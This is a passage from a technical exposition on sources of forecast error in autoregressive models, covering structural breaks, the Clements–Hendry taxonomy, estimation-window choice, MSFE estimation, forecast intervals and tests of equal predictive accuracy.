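The average one-period-ahead error stays at (1 − β₁)δ until the forecaster changes the model, because each forecast includes a partial return to the old mean while the series fluctuates around the new one. The average error h periods ahead is (1 − β₁^h)δ, which includes more of the shift at longer horizons. The table continues the example with an estimated intercept.

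| h | Shock term | Coefficient term, T = 100 | Added by the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 0.02σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 2 | 1.25σ² | 0.03σ² | 2.25σ² |
| 4 | 1.33σ² | 0.04σ² | 3.52σ² |
| Very long | 1.33σ² | 0.04σ² | 4.00σ² |

A change in the slope is usually less harmful if the mean stays the same. For example, when β₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the change causes a forecast error of 0.2 times the latest value's distance from the mean. This adds about 0.21σ² to the MSFE just after the change and 0.08σ² once the series has settled into its new, narrower range. The errors average zero because the latest value is as likely to be above the mean as below it.

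Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, prove that this holds even when the forecaster estimates one autoregression from data before and after the change. If the mean is constant and the shocks have a symmetric distribution, reversing the sign of every shock reverses the sign of the forecast error but leaves the estimated slopes unchanged. Positive and negative errors of the same size are therefore equally likely, whether the slopes or the shock variance changed.

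But a change in the slope often moves the mean too. If the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the intercept stays at σ, the mean, β₀/(1 − β₁), rises from 2σ to 3.33σ, and the forecasts are too low by 0.4σ on average.

### The Clements–Hendry taxonomy

In the 1990s, Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a taxonomy of every source of forecast error, including these changes. Hendry gives it for a system of several variables, and the table shows it for a one-step-ahead forecast from an AR(1). After date T, the true slope and mean change from β₁ and m to β₁* and m*. The estimates are b₁ and m̂, which would approach b̄ and m̄ in a very large sample from before the change.

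| Source of error | Contribution to the forecast error | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the slope | (β₁* − β₁)(Y(T) − m) | Zero |
| Change in the mean | (1 − β₁*)(m* − m) | Not zero |
| Wrong model, slope | (β₁ − b̄)(Y(T) − m) | Zero |
| Wrong model, mean | (1 − b̄)(m − m̄) | Zero if the model has an intercept |
| Estimation of the slope | −(b₁ − b̄)(Y(T) − m) | About zero |
| Estimation of the mean | −(1 − b̄)(m̂ − m̄) | About zero |
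| Mistake in the latest figure | −b̄ × (recorded value − true value) | Zero if such mistakes average zero |
| Future shock | u(T+1) | Zero |

These contributions add up to the forecast error, apart from products of small errors. The last row gives the shock term, and the two estimation rows give the coefficient term. When an AR(1) is fitted to a series with more lags, the approximation error appears as a larger "shock" in the last row. Mistakes in the latest figure commonly come from preliminary data, which statistical agencies later revise.

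Hendry argues that changes in the mean are the main cause of serious forecast failure, where errors are much larger than the model's past record suggested. Estimation error's contribution to the MSFE shrinks like 1/T, but the effects of a wrong model or a change in parameters do not shrink as T grows. A wrong model alone rarely causes unexpectedly large errors. For example, an AR(1) fitted to an AR(2) makes larger errors than necessary, but its residuals are also large, so the forecaster already expects errors of about that size. A sudden failure requires a change in parameters, and in the table only a change in the mean pushes the forecasts in the same direction every time. In a stationary series, the effect of a changed slope also fades as the horizon grows, while the effect of a changed mean builds up.

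Changes in the predictors can also magnify the coefficient term. In an ordinary regression, each uncorrelated combination of predictors contributes σ²/T times the ratio of its new variance to its old variance. In Hendry's example, one combination's variance rises from 0.001 to 0.1. With T = 100, error in its coefficient then adds σ² to the MSFE, a hundred times what it would add if the variance had not changed.

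### The evidence for mean shifts

Economic relationships change. Pesaran and Timmermann cite a 1996 study in which Stock and Watson examined a wide variety of economic series and found instability in most of them. This supports Hendry's premise but does not show that the change is usually in the mean.

Hendry's evidence about the mean is mostly indirect. Forecasters have often found two common adjustments useful, although neither is justified if the model is correct and stable. Both help after a shift in the mean. The intercept correction adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. Differencing, in its simplest form, forecasts no change from the latest value.

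In the earlier AR(1), with β₁ = 0.5 and known coefficients, a shift of δ in the mean causes an average forecast error of (1 − β₁)δ. An intercept correction removes this average error but carries the latest shock into the next forecast. The error is then the difference between two shocks, so the MSFE is 2σ² whatever the size of the shift. Without the correction, the MSFE is σ² + (1 − β₁)²δ². The correction therefore helps only if the shift is larger than 2σ, and it doubles the MSFE if no shift has occurred.

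The no-change forecast does better here. If δ = 2σ, its MSFE is 1.58σ² in the second period after the shift and then falls towards 1.33σ², compared with 2σ² for the unadjusted model. In a series with no shift, its MSFE is a third higher than that of the correct AR(1).

Differencing works well both for a series whose mean has shifted and for one with a unit root, so its success does not show which kind of series it is. The two are easy to confuse because a lasting shift in the mean looks like persistence. If the mean shifts by 2σ halfway through a long sample, a single AR(1) fitted to all the data has a slope of about 0.71, although the true slope is 0.5 throughout.

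The theory is also more informative about average errors than about squared ones. A changed slope raises the MSFE even though its errors cancel on average, and the increase is large when the latest value is far from the mean, as Hendry acknowledges. Forecasts can also fail without a permanent change. The huge forecast errors of spring 2020 came mainly from shocks, many of which soon reversed. So the taxonomy gives a strong reason to look for a shift in the mean when forecasts keep missing in the same direction, but a weaker one when a single forecast misses badly.

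### How much old data to use after a break

After a break (an abrupt, lasting change in the coefficients), re-estimating the model on all the data removes only part of the error. In the example with a shift halfway through a long sample, the pooled AR(1) has an MSFE of 1.14σ². Dropping the first half would bring the MSFE close to σ². But if the break is recent, dropping all the data before it may leave too few observations to estimate the coefficients well.

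Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that some data from before the break can improve the forecast. They derive an exact formula for a regression with one normally distributed predictor, which has mean zero and is independent of the shocks. Let ω² be the variance of the predictor and Δ the change in its coefficient. If the forecaster uses n₁ observations from before the break and n₂ from after it, with n = n₁ + n₂, then

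MSFE = σ² + ω²Δ² × n₁(n₁ + 2)/[n(n + 2)] + σ²/(n − 2)

The estimated coefficient is a weighted average of the old and new ones, plus sampling error. The middle term is the error from giving weight to the old coefficient, and it rises with n₁. The last term is the usual coefficient term, which falls as n₁ increases. The table gives their sum for 20 observations since the break and ω² = σ².

| Observations from before the break | Excess over σ², Δ = 0.2 | Excess over σ², Δ = 0.4 |
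|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| 40 | 3.5% | 8.9% |
| 80 | 3.6% | 11.3% |

For the smaller break, using about 40 old observations is best, and using all 80 is almost as good. For the larger break, using only about four is best, and they hardly help. Old data are also more useful if the shocks were smaller before the break, because those observations then provide more information about the coefficient.

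In an autoregression, the lagged values depend on past shocks, so the formula is only approximate. If the series was more persistent before the break, including some pre-break data can offset part of the usual downward bias in the estimated slope.

The harder problem is that forecasters rarely know when the break happened or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann compare several solutions:

- estimate the date of the break and use only later data
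- estimate its date and size, then calculate the best window from the trade-off above
- choose the window that would have given the best forecasts over the last quarter of the sample
- average the forecasts from many windows.

They test these methods on 5,000 simulated samples for each of several kinds of break, using a model that forecasts a variable from its own lag and the lag of another variable. In one experiment, a small break occurs after 25 of 100 observations, so about 75 observations should be used. The second method uses 87 on average, because the estimated date of the break tends to be too early. With a larger break, it uses 78 or 79.

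Small breaks are hard to date, so averaging forecasts across windows works best. For large breaks, estimating the date works better. Using only the data since the estimated break generally gives slightly better forecasts than calculating the ideal window from the trade-off, because errors in the estimated size of the break outweigh the theoretical gain. If there is no break, the full sample is best, but choosing a window by past performance or averaging across windows raises the MSFE by only 2% or 3%. The full sample is also best when only the shock variance changes.

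The long-run mean stays constant in these simulations, but using the full sample still gives the worst forecasts of all the methods when the slope falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Changes in the slope alone can therefore justify adjusting the estimation window, even if changes in the mean are more damaging.

Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) later modified the trade-off in a way that lowered the forecast error in their simulations. In *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, Nocciola extended the analysis to groups of unit-root series that move together in the long run, and again found conditions under which data from before a break improve the forecast.

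All these methods assume that no new break occurs before the date being forecast. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann drop that assumption in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*. They use the size and spacing of past breaks to estimate how likely new ones are and how far the coefficients might move, and average the forecasts over these possibilities. Their method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than the alternatives they tried. It can't predict the date or direction of a particular break, but it includes the risk of one in the forecast's uncertainty.

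## Estimating the forecast error and building intervals

The formulas for the MSFE contain σ², which a forecaster doesn't know and has to estimate from past data. Three common estimates of the size of future errors are the standard error of the regression (SER), Akaike's final prediction error and the average of pseudo out-of-sample errors. The table shows what each includes for a one-step-ahead forecast.

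| Estimate | Shock term | Coefficient term | Omitted lags | Changes in the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SER | Yes | No | Yes, through larger residuals | Only as an average over the sample |
| Final prediction error | Yes | Yes, by formula | Yes, through larger residuals | Only as an average over the sample |
| Pseudo out-of-sample errors | Yes | Yes, for smaller samples | Yes | Yes, if they affect the test period |

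### Two estimates from the residuals

The formula for the SER is

SER = √[(sum of squared residuals)/(T − k)]

If the model is correct, the squared SER estimates only σ², the shock term. *Introduction to Time Series Regression and Forecasting* gives the SER as the first of three ways to estimate the RMSFE, on the grounds that the coefficient term is much smaller than σ² in a large sample. If the model omits useful lags, their effect stays in the residuals, so the SER also includes the approximation error.

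Akaike's final prediction error (FPE) adds the coefficient term by multiplying the squared SER by 1 + k/T:

FPE = SER² × (1 + k/T) = (mean squared residual) × (T + k)/(T − k)

The square root of the FPE estimates the RMSFE. For the two models of the change in US inflation, with T = 172, the results in percentage points are:

| | AR(1) | AR(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared residuals | 470.7 | 397.1 |
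| T − k | 170 | 167 |
| SER | 1.664 | 1.542 |
| Square root of the FPE | 1.674 | 1.564 |
| Approximate standard error of the SER | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Coefficient error adds only 0.01 points to the AR(1)'s estimated RMSFE and 0.02 to the AR(4)'s. The uncertainty about σ is larger. With normal shocks, the SER has a standard error of about σ/√(2(T − k)), which for the AR(4) is roughly four times the correction for coefficient error. The correction is still worth making because omitting it makes the estimate too low on average, while sampling error in the SER can make it too high or too low.

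The FPE relies on the k/T rule, so it suits a one-step forecast of a stationary series with constant shock variance. It averages over possible latest values and is too low for a series with a unit root.

The FPE also leaves out the error from choosing the model. Grigoryeva and Ortega say that knowledge of this error is much more rudimentary than knowledge of estimation error. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, measure it on simulated series with ARIMA models, which extend autoregressions with differencing and lagged shocks. They compare a version that chooses the number of lags and differences automatically with one that is given the correct numbers and estimates only the coefficients. With 24 observations, automatic selection raises the average error over the next 12 periods by 10% to 14% for three non-seasonal processes, one of them an AR(1). The FPE adds only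 about 4% to the one-step RMSFE of an AR(1) with an intercept in a sample of that size, so choosing a model from a short series can add more error than estimating its coefficients.

### Pseudo out-of-sample errors

The third estimate comes from forecasts of past dates, each made using only earlier data. A real record of past forecasts would serve the same purpose, but few models have one. The steps are:

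1. Choose a number R of observations for the first estimation sample, which leaves P = T − R dates to forecast.
2. Estimate the model on the first R observations, forecast the next value and record the error.
3. Move forward by one date, estimate the model again and make the next forecast.
4. Continue to the end of the data, then average the squared errors.

As a formula, the estimate is

estimated MSFE = (1/P) Σ [Y(t+1) − Ŷ(t+1)]², for t = R, …, T − 1

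These steps describe the recursive scheme (Clark and McCracken, 2010, *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*), in which the estimation sample grows over time. Under the rolling scheme, the forecaster re-estimates the model on only the latest R observations. Under the fixed scheme, the forecaster estimates the coefficients once, from the first R observations.

All three schemes use smaller samples than the final forecast, so they tend to overstate that forecast's coefficient term. Suppose a forecaster splits the 172 quarters of inflation data in half. For the AR(4), the k/T rule gives an average coefficient term of 4.0% of σ² under the recursive scheme and 5.8% under the other two, compared with 2.9% for a forecast that uses all 172 quarters.

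A larger R makes the test forecasts more like the final one but leaves fewer of them. Clark and McCracken find little guidance on this choice in the literature. Researchers have used values of P/R from 0.05 to 10, and equal splits are fairly common.

Pseudo out-of-sample errors include the effect of estimating the coefficients, without requiring a formula for it. They can also reveal problems that residuals average away. If shocks have become larger in recent years, for example, recent forecast errors will be larger too, while the SER will still reflect the smaller shocks of earlier years. If the forecaster chooses the lags again at each date, the forecast errors also include the effect of that choice.

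The exercise still does not fully reproduce real forecasting, because a forecaster at the time would have had the unrevised figures. Reproducing those conditions requires the data as they stood at each date. Clark and McCracken note that two regional Federal Reserve banks provide such data for US series.

### A published example for US inflation

The slides report a pseudo out-of-sample RMSFE for a model with four lags of the change in inflation and four lags of unemployment. The estimation sample starts in 1982 because a test for changing coefficients indicated a break at the end of 1981. The RMSFE for the 24 quarters from 1999 to 2004 is 1.32 points, compared with an SER of 1.30 for 1982 to 1998.

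The estimate of 1.32 is well below the FPE estimate of 1.56 for the AR(4), but the two are for different models and periods. Over the full sample, adding unemployment lowers the SER from 1.54 to 1.39. Dropping the years before 1982 and after 1998 lowers it further, to 1.30.

The gap between 1.30 and 1.32 is smaller than the k/T rule implies. With nine coefficients and an estimation sample that grows from 68 to 91 quarters during the test, a σ of 1.30 should give an RMSFE of about 1.37. But an RMSFE from P independent normal errors has a standard error of about RMSFE/√(2P), which is 0.19 points when P = 24. The result is therefore compatible with a coefficient term of the predicted size, no coefficient term, or one several times larger.

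According to the slides, the close match suggests that the model forecasts about as well out of sample as in sample. The comparison is a fair check for a serious breakdown, but with only 24 forecasts, it could easily miss a 20% rise in the RMSFE.

### What a gap between the estimates can show

If the pseudo out-of-sample RMSFE is well above the square root of the FPE, omitted lags are probably not the main reason, because they raise both. More likely explanations are:

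- The coefficients or the mean of the series changed.
- Shocks were larger in the test period.
- The analyst searched through many models and overfitted the data.
- The k/T rule understates the coefficient term, perhaps because the sample is short or the series has a unit root.

A pseudo out-of-sample RMSFE well below the FPE estimate usually means that the test period was unusually calm.

The errors can help narrow down the cause. A shift in the mean pushes them in one direction, while larger shocks make them bigger in both directions. In the inflation test, the average error was 0.11 points with a standard error of 0.27, which gives no sign of a shift. Clark and McCracken describe studies that run the test over two separate periods to see whether accuracy has changed.

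Each forecast error is u − d, where u is the shock and d is the effect of coefficient error. With real data, a forecaster can observe this difference but not u and d separately.

Averaging squared forecast errors over many dates helps very little in detecting the coefficient term. For the AR(4), that term is about 2.9% of σ². Even if σ were known, the average of P squared errors would have a standard error of about √(2/P) times σ². It would take about 9,500 quarterly forecasts, or more than 2,000 years of data, for this standard error to fall to half the coefficient term.

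In 1996, the econometrician Kenneth West worked out how far the average from a pseudo out-of-sample test is likely to be from the value it estimates. Clark and McCracken explain that in large samples, the randomness of the shocks dominates and coefficient error doesn't affect this result, provided the forecaster estimates the model by least squares and measures accuracy by squared error.

In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true coefficients and can therefore measure both parts:

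1. Generate a series from known coefficients and random shocks.
2. Estimate the coefficients from all but the last value.
3. Forecast the last value with the estimated coefficients and again with the true ones. The difference is d.
4. Repeat many times and average d².

This average estimates the coefficient term without noise from the final shock. For an AR(1) with an intercept, T = 19 and 1,000 repetitions, its standard error is roughly 0.01σ², compared with about 0.05σ² for the average of the full squared errors. But the estimate applies only to the simulated process, which may differ from the process that produced the real data.

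### The normal forecast interval

A forecaster can use the estimated RMSFE to give a range of likely outcomes. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% forecast interval is

forecast ± 1.96 × RMSFE

For US inflation in the first quarter of 2005, the AR(1) forecast is 3.1% and the estimated RMSFE is 1.67 points, so the interval runs from −0.2% to 6.4%. The AR(4) interval runs from 0.9% to 7.0%. Actual inflation was 2.4%, which is inside both intervals. Some forecasters prefer a 67% interval, which is roughly the forecast plus or minus one RMSFE. The AR(4) forecast error was 1.55 points, so the outcome was almost exactly on the edge of the model's 67% interval.

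A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown number, such as a coefficient, and its width shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A 95% forecast interval has to allow for the next shock, so its half-width cannot shrink below about 1.96σ, however large the sample.

The coverage of an interval is the proportion of outcomes that fall inside it over many repetitions. Using the SER in place of the RMSFE makes coverage too low because it leaves out the error in the estimated coefficients and treats the estimate of σ as exact.

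We can approximate both effects for an AR(1) with an intercept, T = 30 and a 90% interval. Coefficient error makes the RMSFE about 3% larger than σ, which lowers coverage to about 88.9%. Error in the estimate of σ lowers it by about the same amount again, to about 87.7%. For the 95% interval from the AR(4) model of inflation, the same calculation gives coverage of 94.5%, so neither effect matters much with 172 quarters.

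### Correcting the interval by formula

One step ahead, the regression formula for the conditional MSFE corrects for coefficient error, and Student's t distribution corrects for error in σ. The interval becomes

forecast ± t × SER × √[1 + x'(X'X)⁻¹x]

Here t is the critical value of the t distribution with T − k degrees of freedom. With T = 30, k = 2 and 90% coverage, it is 1.70 instead of the normal distribution's 1.64. Together, the two corrections widen the interval by about 7% on average. The interval also widens when the latest values are unusual.

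This formula is exact for a regression with fixed predictors and normal errors, but only approximate for an autoregression. Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, tested it on 50,000 simulated AR(1) series for each of several slopes, with T = 30. The uncorrected 90% intervals had coverage below 88%, in line with the calculation above. The corrected intervals had coverage close to 90% for most slopes, and still 89.4% when the slope was 0.9.

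Estima's *forecast performance*, another page of the RATS manual, points out that there is no such simple formula for forecasts further ahead. Grigoryeva and Ortega derive an explicit formula for the total MSFE several steps ahead without requiring a stationary sample. Most other corrections use simulation.

### Simulating the uncertainty in the coefficients

Helske and Nyblom's method is Bayesian. It treats the coefficients and σ as uncertain quantities and averages the forecast distribution over their plausible values. The steps for a forecast h periods ahead are:

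1. Draw a value of σ² by dividing the sum of squared residuals by a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with T − k degrees of freedom.
2. Draw a set of coefficients from a normal distribution centred on the least-squares estimates, with variance matrix σ²(X'X)⁻¹.
3. For these values, calculate the h-step forecast and the variance due to future shocks. Together they define a normal distribution for the outcome.
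4. Repeat many times and average the distributions.
5. For a 90% interval, find the points with 5% of the averaged distribution below and above them.

These steps assume a uniform prior, which gives equal weight to all values of the coefficients and of log σ before seeing the data. The resulting interval is the same as the corrected regression interval for a one-step-ahead forecast.

Helske and Nyblom apply the method to annual GDP growth in the UK and Spain, using AR(1) models fitted to data from 1962 to 2001. The estimated slopes are 0.35 and 0.65, respectively. They simulate new series from the fitted models to measure coverage. The table gives the results for 90% intervals.

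| Country and method | One year ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| UK, uncorrected | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| UK, Bayesian | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Spain, uncorrected | 88.1% | 85.0% |
| Spain, Bayesian | 89.9% | 89.2% |

The uncorrected interval does worst for Spain ten years ahead. With a slope of 0.65 and about 40 observations, error in the estimated mean adds roughly 12% to the long-run MSFE, which by itself would reduce coverage to about 88%. Much of the remaining shortfall probably comes from least squares underestimating the slope, which also makes the estimated variance of distant outcomes too small. In simulations of AR(2) models with 30 observations, uncorrected intervals were again worst for persistent series at long horizons.

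The choice of prior can matter in a short sample. For Spain ten years ahead, the interval runs from −1.1% to 8.0% under the uniform prior, but the upper limit is 9.8% under Jeffreys's prior, another common choice. Jeffreys's prior gives more weight to slopes close to 1 when a series begins far from its long-run mean, as the Spanish series did. Helske and Nyblom prefer the uniform prior in this case.

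The method assumes normal shocks, but moderate departures from normality reduce coverage only slightly. When Helske and Nyblom simulated shocks with fatter tails, coverage usually fell by a percentage point or less.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap replaces the normal distribution with the model's own residuals. *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (2023) warns that simulating future values from a fitted model does not capture the variability from estimating it. The remedy is to estimate the model again on artificial data. For an ordinary autoregression, the steps are:

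1. Fit the model and save the residuals.
2. Build an artificial series from the estimated coefficients, using randomly drawn residuals as the shocks.
3. Estimate the coefficients again from the artificial series.
4. Generate an artificial future value with the original coefficients and more drawn residuals.
5. Forecast that value with the new coefficients and record the forecast error.
6. Repeat many times, then add the 5% and 95% points of the recorded errors to the real forecast to get a 90% interval.

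This procedure treats the original estimates as the true coefficients and the new estimates as the original ones. Each recorded error therefore includes both a shock and the effect of coefficient error. To account for an unusual latest value, the future value and its forecast should both start from the actual latest values of the series.

Re-estimation is quick for an autoregression but can be slow for a large model. Parrella and Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*, simulate future stock market volatility from a neural network that they train only once. They draw shocks from the residuals to reproduce the fat tails of financial returns, and widen the intervals to counter undercoverage. Combining the two adjustments brings coverage closest to the target.

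### When the model is wrong or changes

The corrections for coefficient error assume that the model is right and will stay right. In 2009, after the financial crisis, growth in both the UK and Spain fell far below Helske and Nyblom's 90% intervals. Allowing for coefficient error had widened the intervals, substantially for Spain, but they would have needed a coverage of 99.8% for the UK and 99.2% for Spain to include the outcomes.

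A change in the series can also make intervals too wide. Ebrahim and colleagues tested 80% intervals on nine kinds of simulated series with 24 to 200 observations. On average, intervals from classical methods covered less than 80% of outcomes with 24 observations and at least 80% with 96 or more. Automatic ARIMA's coverage averaged 79.4% over all the series, but for a typical combination of process and sample size, it was 6.6 percentage points too high or too low.

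In one of the nine processes, the level jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise 70% of the way through the sample. The classical 80% intervals then covered 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes, because the jump inflated the estimated variance and kept the intervals very wide even after the series had settled at its new level. Google's TimesFM-3, a neural network trained in advance on many other series, covered 83% to 89% of outcomes with intervals about half as wide.

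### Intervals from past forecast errors

Another approach is to build the interval directly from pseudo out-of-sample errors, without assuming a distribution for the shocks. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, studies a simple version:

1. For each past date, fit the model to the data available then and record the absolute forecast error.
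2. Keep the m most recent errors.
3. Find the value that at least 90% of them do not exceed.
4. Add this value to the new forecast and subtract it to get a 90% interval.

Such an interval accounts for every source of error that affected the recent forecasts, including omitted lags and coefficient error. Choosing m is difficult because using few errors makes the estimate of the 90% point noisy, while using many may bring in errors from a time when the series behaved differently.

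Halkiewicz shows that if the distribution of errors changes steadily over time, the best m grows in proportion to T^(2/3), which means that m = c × T^(2/3) for some constant c. When T = 172, T^(2/3) is about 31. The constant depends on unknown features of the series, so Halkiewicz recommends testing values of m from 0.1 to 4 times T^(2/3).

Even without any change in the series, coverage can be slightly too low when m is small. With 31 past errors, the half-width of a 90% interval is the 28th smallest absolute error. If the new absolute error is equally likely to have any rank among the 32, the interval contains the new observation with probability 28/32, or 87.5%. Using the 29th smallest raises this to 90.6%.

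Halkiewicz tested the method on six real series and 93 from the M4 forecasting competition. Coverage was within two percentage points of the 90% target at short and medium horizons. Intervals built from recent errors scored better than those built from the whole history in 86% of comparisons. The score rewards narrow intervals and penalizes outcomes outside them.

A sudden change is harder to handle. In simulations from *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), most methods of this kind had coverage close to the 90% target for a stationary AR(1). When the forecasting model developed a new systematic error, coverage fell to between 81% and 84% for several methods, including one that used only a window of recent errors. Coverage stayed near 90% for methods that gave gradually more weight to recent errors and for an adaptive method that widens the interval after outcomes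 fall outside it.

Central banks also use past errors to show how uncertain their forecasts are. Since 2007, the Federal Reserve has published the average size of past forecast errors alongside its policymakers' projections, using a method developed by its economists David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip. These averages come from real forecasts, so they reflect judgement and data revisions as well as future shocks and coefficient error.

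The spread of the policymakers' own projections measures only how much they disagree with each other. In July 2004, their forecasts of US economic growth in 2005 ranged from 3.5% to 4%, but all of them could have been wrong by much more than half a point.

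## Choosing among forecasts and reducing the coefficient error

The shock term is usually by far the largest part of the MSFE, but it can't help a forecaster choose between methods. Forecasts made from the same past values all face the same next shock. If two forecasts differ from the oracle forecast by d₁ and d₂, the difference between their MSFEs is

E[d₁²] − E[d₂²]

Suppose one method has an MSFE of 1.03σ² and another has 1.01σ². Switching to the second lowers the MSFE by only 2%, but it removes two-thirds of the error that a forecaster can reduce. In a stable series with enough lags in the model, all of that reducible error comes from errors in the estimated coefficients.

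### Adding up the errors over many forecasts

Lin and Wei (2006), in *Forecasting unstable processes*, study a forecaster who re-estimates an autoregression at every date and then forecasts the next value. Over T forecasts, the future shocks contribute about σ²T to the total squared error. If the coefficient term at date t is gσ²/t, coefficient error contributes

gσ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) ≈ gσ² ln T

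For a model with p lags and no intercept, g is p if the series is stationary and p + 1 if it has one unit root. Correctly imposing the unit root leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate and lowers g from p + 1 to p − 1, which reduces the total squared forecast error by 2σ² ln T. With T = 1,000, the reduction is about 14σ², compared with 1,000σ² from the shocks.

Wei proved an earlier version of this result in 1987, showing that the accumulated coefficient error is close to gσ² ln T with high probability in a long sample. Lin and Wei prove that the ratio of the accumulated error to gσ² ln T converges for almost every individual series, provided that any unit roots equal 1 or −1.

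They also simulate AR(3) models with σ² = 1, using 1,000 replications. Each model has two roots of 0.5 and a third root of 1, 0.99, 0.95 or 0.5. The largest root determines how slowly the effect of a shock eventually fades, as β₁ does in an AR(1). The forecasts begin after the first 10 observations. The table gives the accumulated coefficient error for forecasts that estimate all the coefficients and for forecasts that impose a unit root.

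| T | Root 1, estimated | Root 1, imposed | Root 0.95, estimated | Unit root falsely imposed | Root 0.5, estimated | Unit root falsely imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5 | 12.3 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 21.1 | 23.2 |
| 200 | 27.6 | 14.7 | 27.7 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 37.6 |
| 600 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 29.0 | 88.1 |
| 1,000 | 36.6 | 19.9 | 35.4 | 44.4 | 31.2 | 136.9 |

Imposing a unit root nearly halves the accumulated error if the process has one, but more than quadruples it by T = 1,000 if all the roots are 0.5. In the second case, the error grows by about 12 for every 100 forecasts instead of like ln T, because the wrong model adds an approximation error that more data can't remove.

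When the largest root is 0.95, imposing the false unit root gives a lower total error than the unrestricted model until about T = 600. But this advantage comes entirely from the first 100 observations, and between T = 100 and T = 200 the false restriction already adds more error than the unrestricted model, 4.8 compared with 3.9. A forecaster who picks the method with the lowest total could therefore keep using the restriction long after it has stopped helping. One remedy is to leave the early errors out of the total. *Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series* (Ing, 2007) shows that the starting date can also matter greatly when a forecaster uses accumulated errors to choose the number of lags.

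Lin and Wei fit a line through the origin to each column, with ln(T − 10) on the horizontal axis. The next table compares the fitted slopes with the theory. The last column uses only the growth between T = 500 and T = 1,000, so the early forecasts don't affect it.

| Model | Slope in theory | Fitted slope | Slope from T = 500 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root 1, estimated | 4 | 5.28 | 5.5 |
| Root 1, imposed | 2 | 2.86 | 3.2 |
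| All roots 0.5, estimated | 3 | 4.56 | 4.2 |

Lin and Wei conclude that the first two rows match the theory. Straight lines fit very closely, but their slopes are steeper than the theory predicts, even in the later part of the sample. A likely reason is that the simulation also estimated an intercept, which would raise the theoretical slopes to 5, 3 and 4. The total squared errors also imply a shock variance of about 1.05 instead of the stated 1, which would explain most of the small remaining gap.

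The printed results for a largest root of 0.99 are identical to those for a root of 1, to the last decimal place. Two different models would not produce exactly the same averages, so a copying error is more likely than the explanation Lin and Wei give, which is that the difference between the two roots hardly matters one step ahead. The table therefore has no usable evidence about a root of 0.99.

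### How shocks hide the difference

With a true unit root and T = 1,000, the total squared error in the simulation is 1,076.8 when the forecaster estimates all the coefficients, and only 36.6 of that is coefficient error. Imposing the unit root lowers the total by 1.5%, to 1,060.6. These are averages over 1,000 series, but a forecaster usually has only one. The sum of 1,000 squared normal shocks has a standard deviation of about 45σ², which is larger than the total coefficient error.

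Comparing both forecasts on the same dates removes most of this noise, because the squared shocks cancel. Suppose a small model is correct and has negligible coefficient error, while a larger model adds q needless coefficients. Let r be the larger model's forecast minus the smaller model's. The larger model's squared error exceeds the smaller model's by

(u − r)² − u² = r² − 2ur

The average of r² is the cost of the extra coefficients, qσ²/T. The average of ur is zero, but its variation is what hides this cost. The standard deviation of 2ur is about 2σ²√(q/T), far larger than the cost itself when T is large. Averaging over P independent forecasts gives a standard error of 2σ²√(q/(TP)). The cost is twice this standard error when

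P = 16T/q

For US inflation, with T = 172, detecting the three needless coefficients of an AR(4) when an AR(1) is correct would take about 900 quarterly forecasts, or 230 years. Detecting one needless coefficient would take nearly 700 years. These estimates are rough because they treat forecasts from overlapping samples as independent. For a needless intercept estimated from the latest T values, allowing for the overlap reduces the number of forecasts needed to about a third, but collecting them would still take more than 200 years.

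It is easier to detect that a model omits a useful lag. With T = 100 and a partial autocorrelation of 0.3, the same calculation gives about 200 as the number of forecasts needed. A test on past data can therefore reveal a badly chosen model, but it will rarely show which of two good models is better.

### Tests of equal accuracy

The simplest formal test divides the average difference in squared errors by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. West's theory justifies this comparison for models estimated by least squares, as long as neither model is a special case of the other. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions* (Clark and McCracken, 2013) adds that with other measures of accuracy, the standard error may need extra terms to account for coefficient error, unless the number of test forecasts is small relative to the estimation sample.

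The theory fails for nested models, in which the small model is the large one with some coefficients set to zero. An AR(1) is nested in an AR(4), for example. If the extra coefficients really are zero, the two forecasts become identical as the sample grows. The average difference in squared errors and its standard error then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio does not follow a normal distribution. Clark and McCracken worked out the correct distributions in earlier papers. In practice, a forecaster can approximate them with a bootstrap:

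1. Generate artificial data from the small model.
2. Repeat the whole forecasting exercise on these data with both models and calculate the test statistic.
3. Do this several hundred times, and reject equal accuracy if the real statistic is larger than, say, 90% of the artificial ones.

Clark and McCracken check this method on 2,000 simulated data sets that resemble US output growth, inflation and interest rates. Each variable follows its own AR(4), so a vector autoregression for all three has eight unnecessary coefficients in each equation. At the 10% level, the tests wrongly indicate that the extra lags are useful about 10% of the time, which is the intended rate.

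Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, suggest a simpler correction. When the extra coefficients are zero, estimating them adds noise to the larger model's forecasts, so its MSFE should be higher than the small model's. An ordinary comparison is therefore biased against finding predictive value in the extra variables. The correction subtracts the average of r², the squared difference between the two forecasts, from the larger model's MSFE. In the notation above, the larger model's adjusted squared error is

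(u − r)² − r² = u² − 2ur

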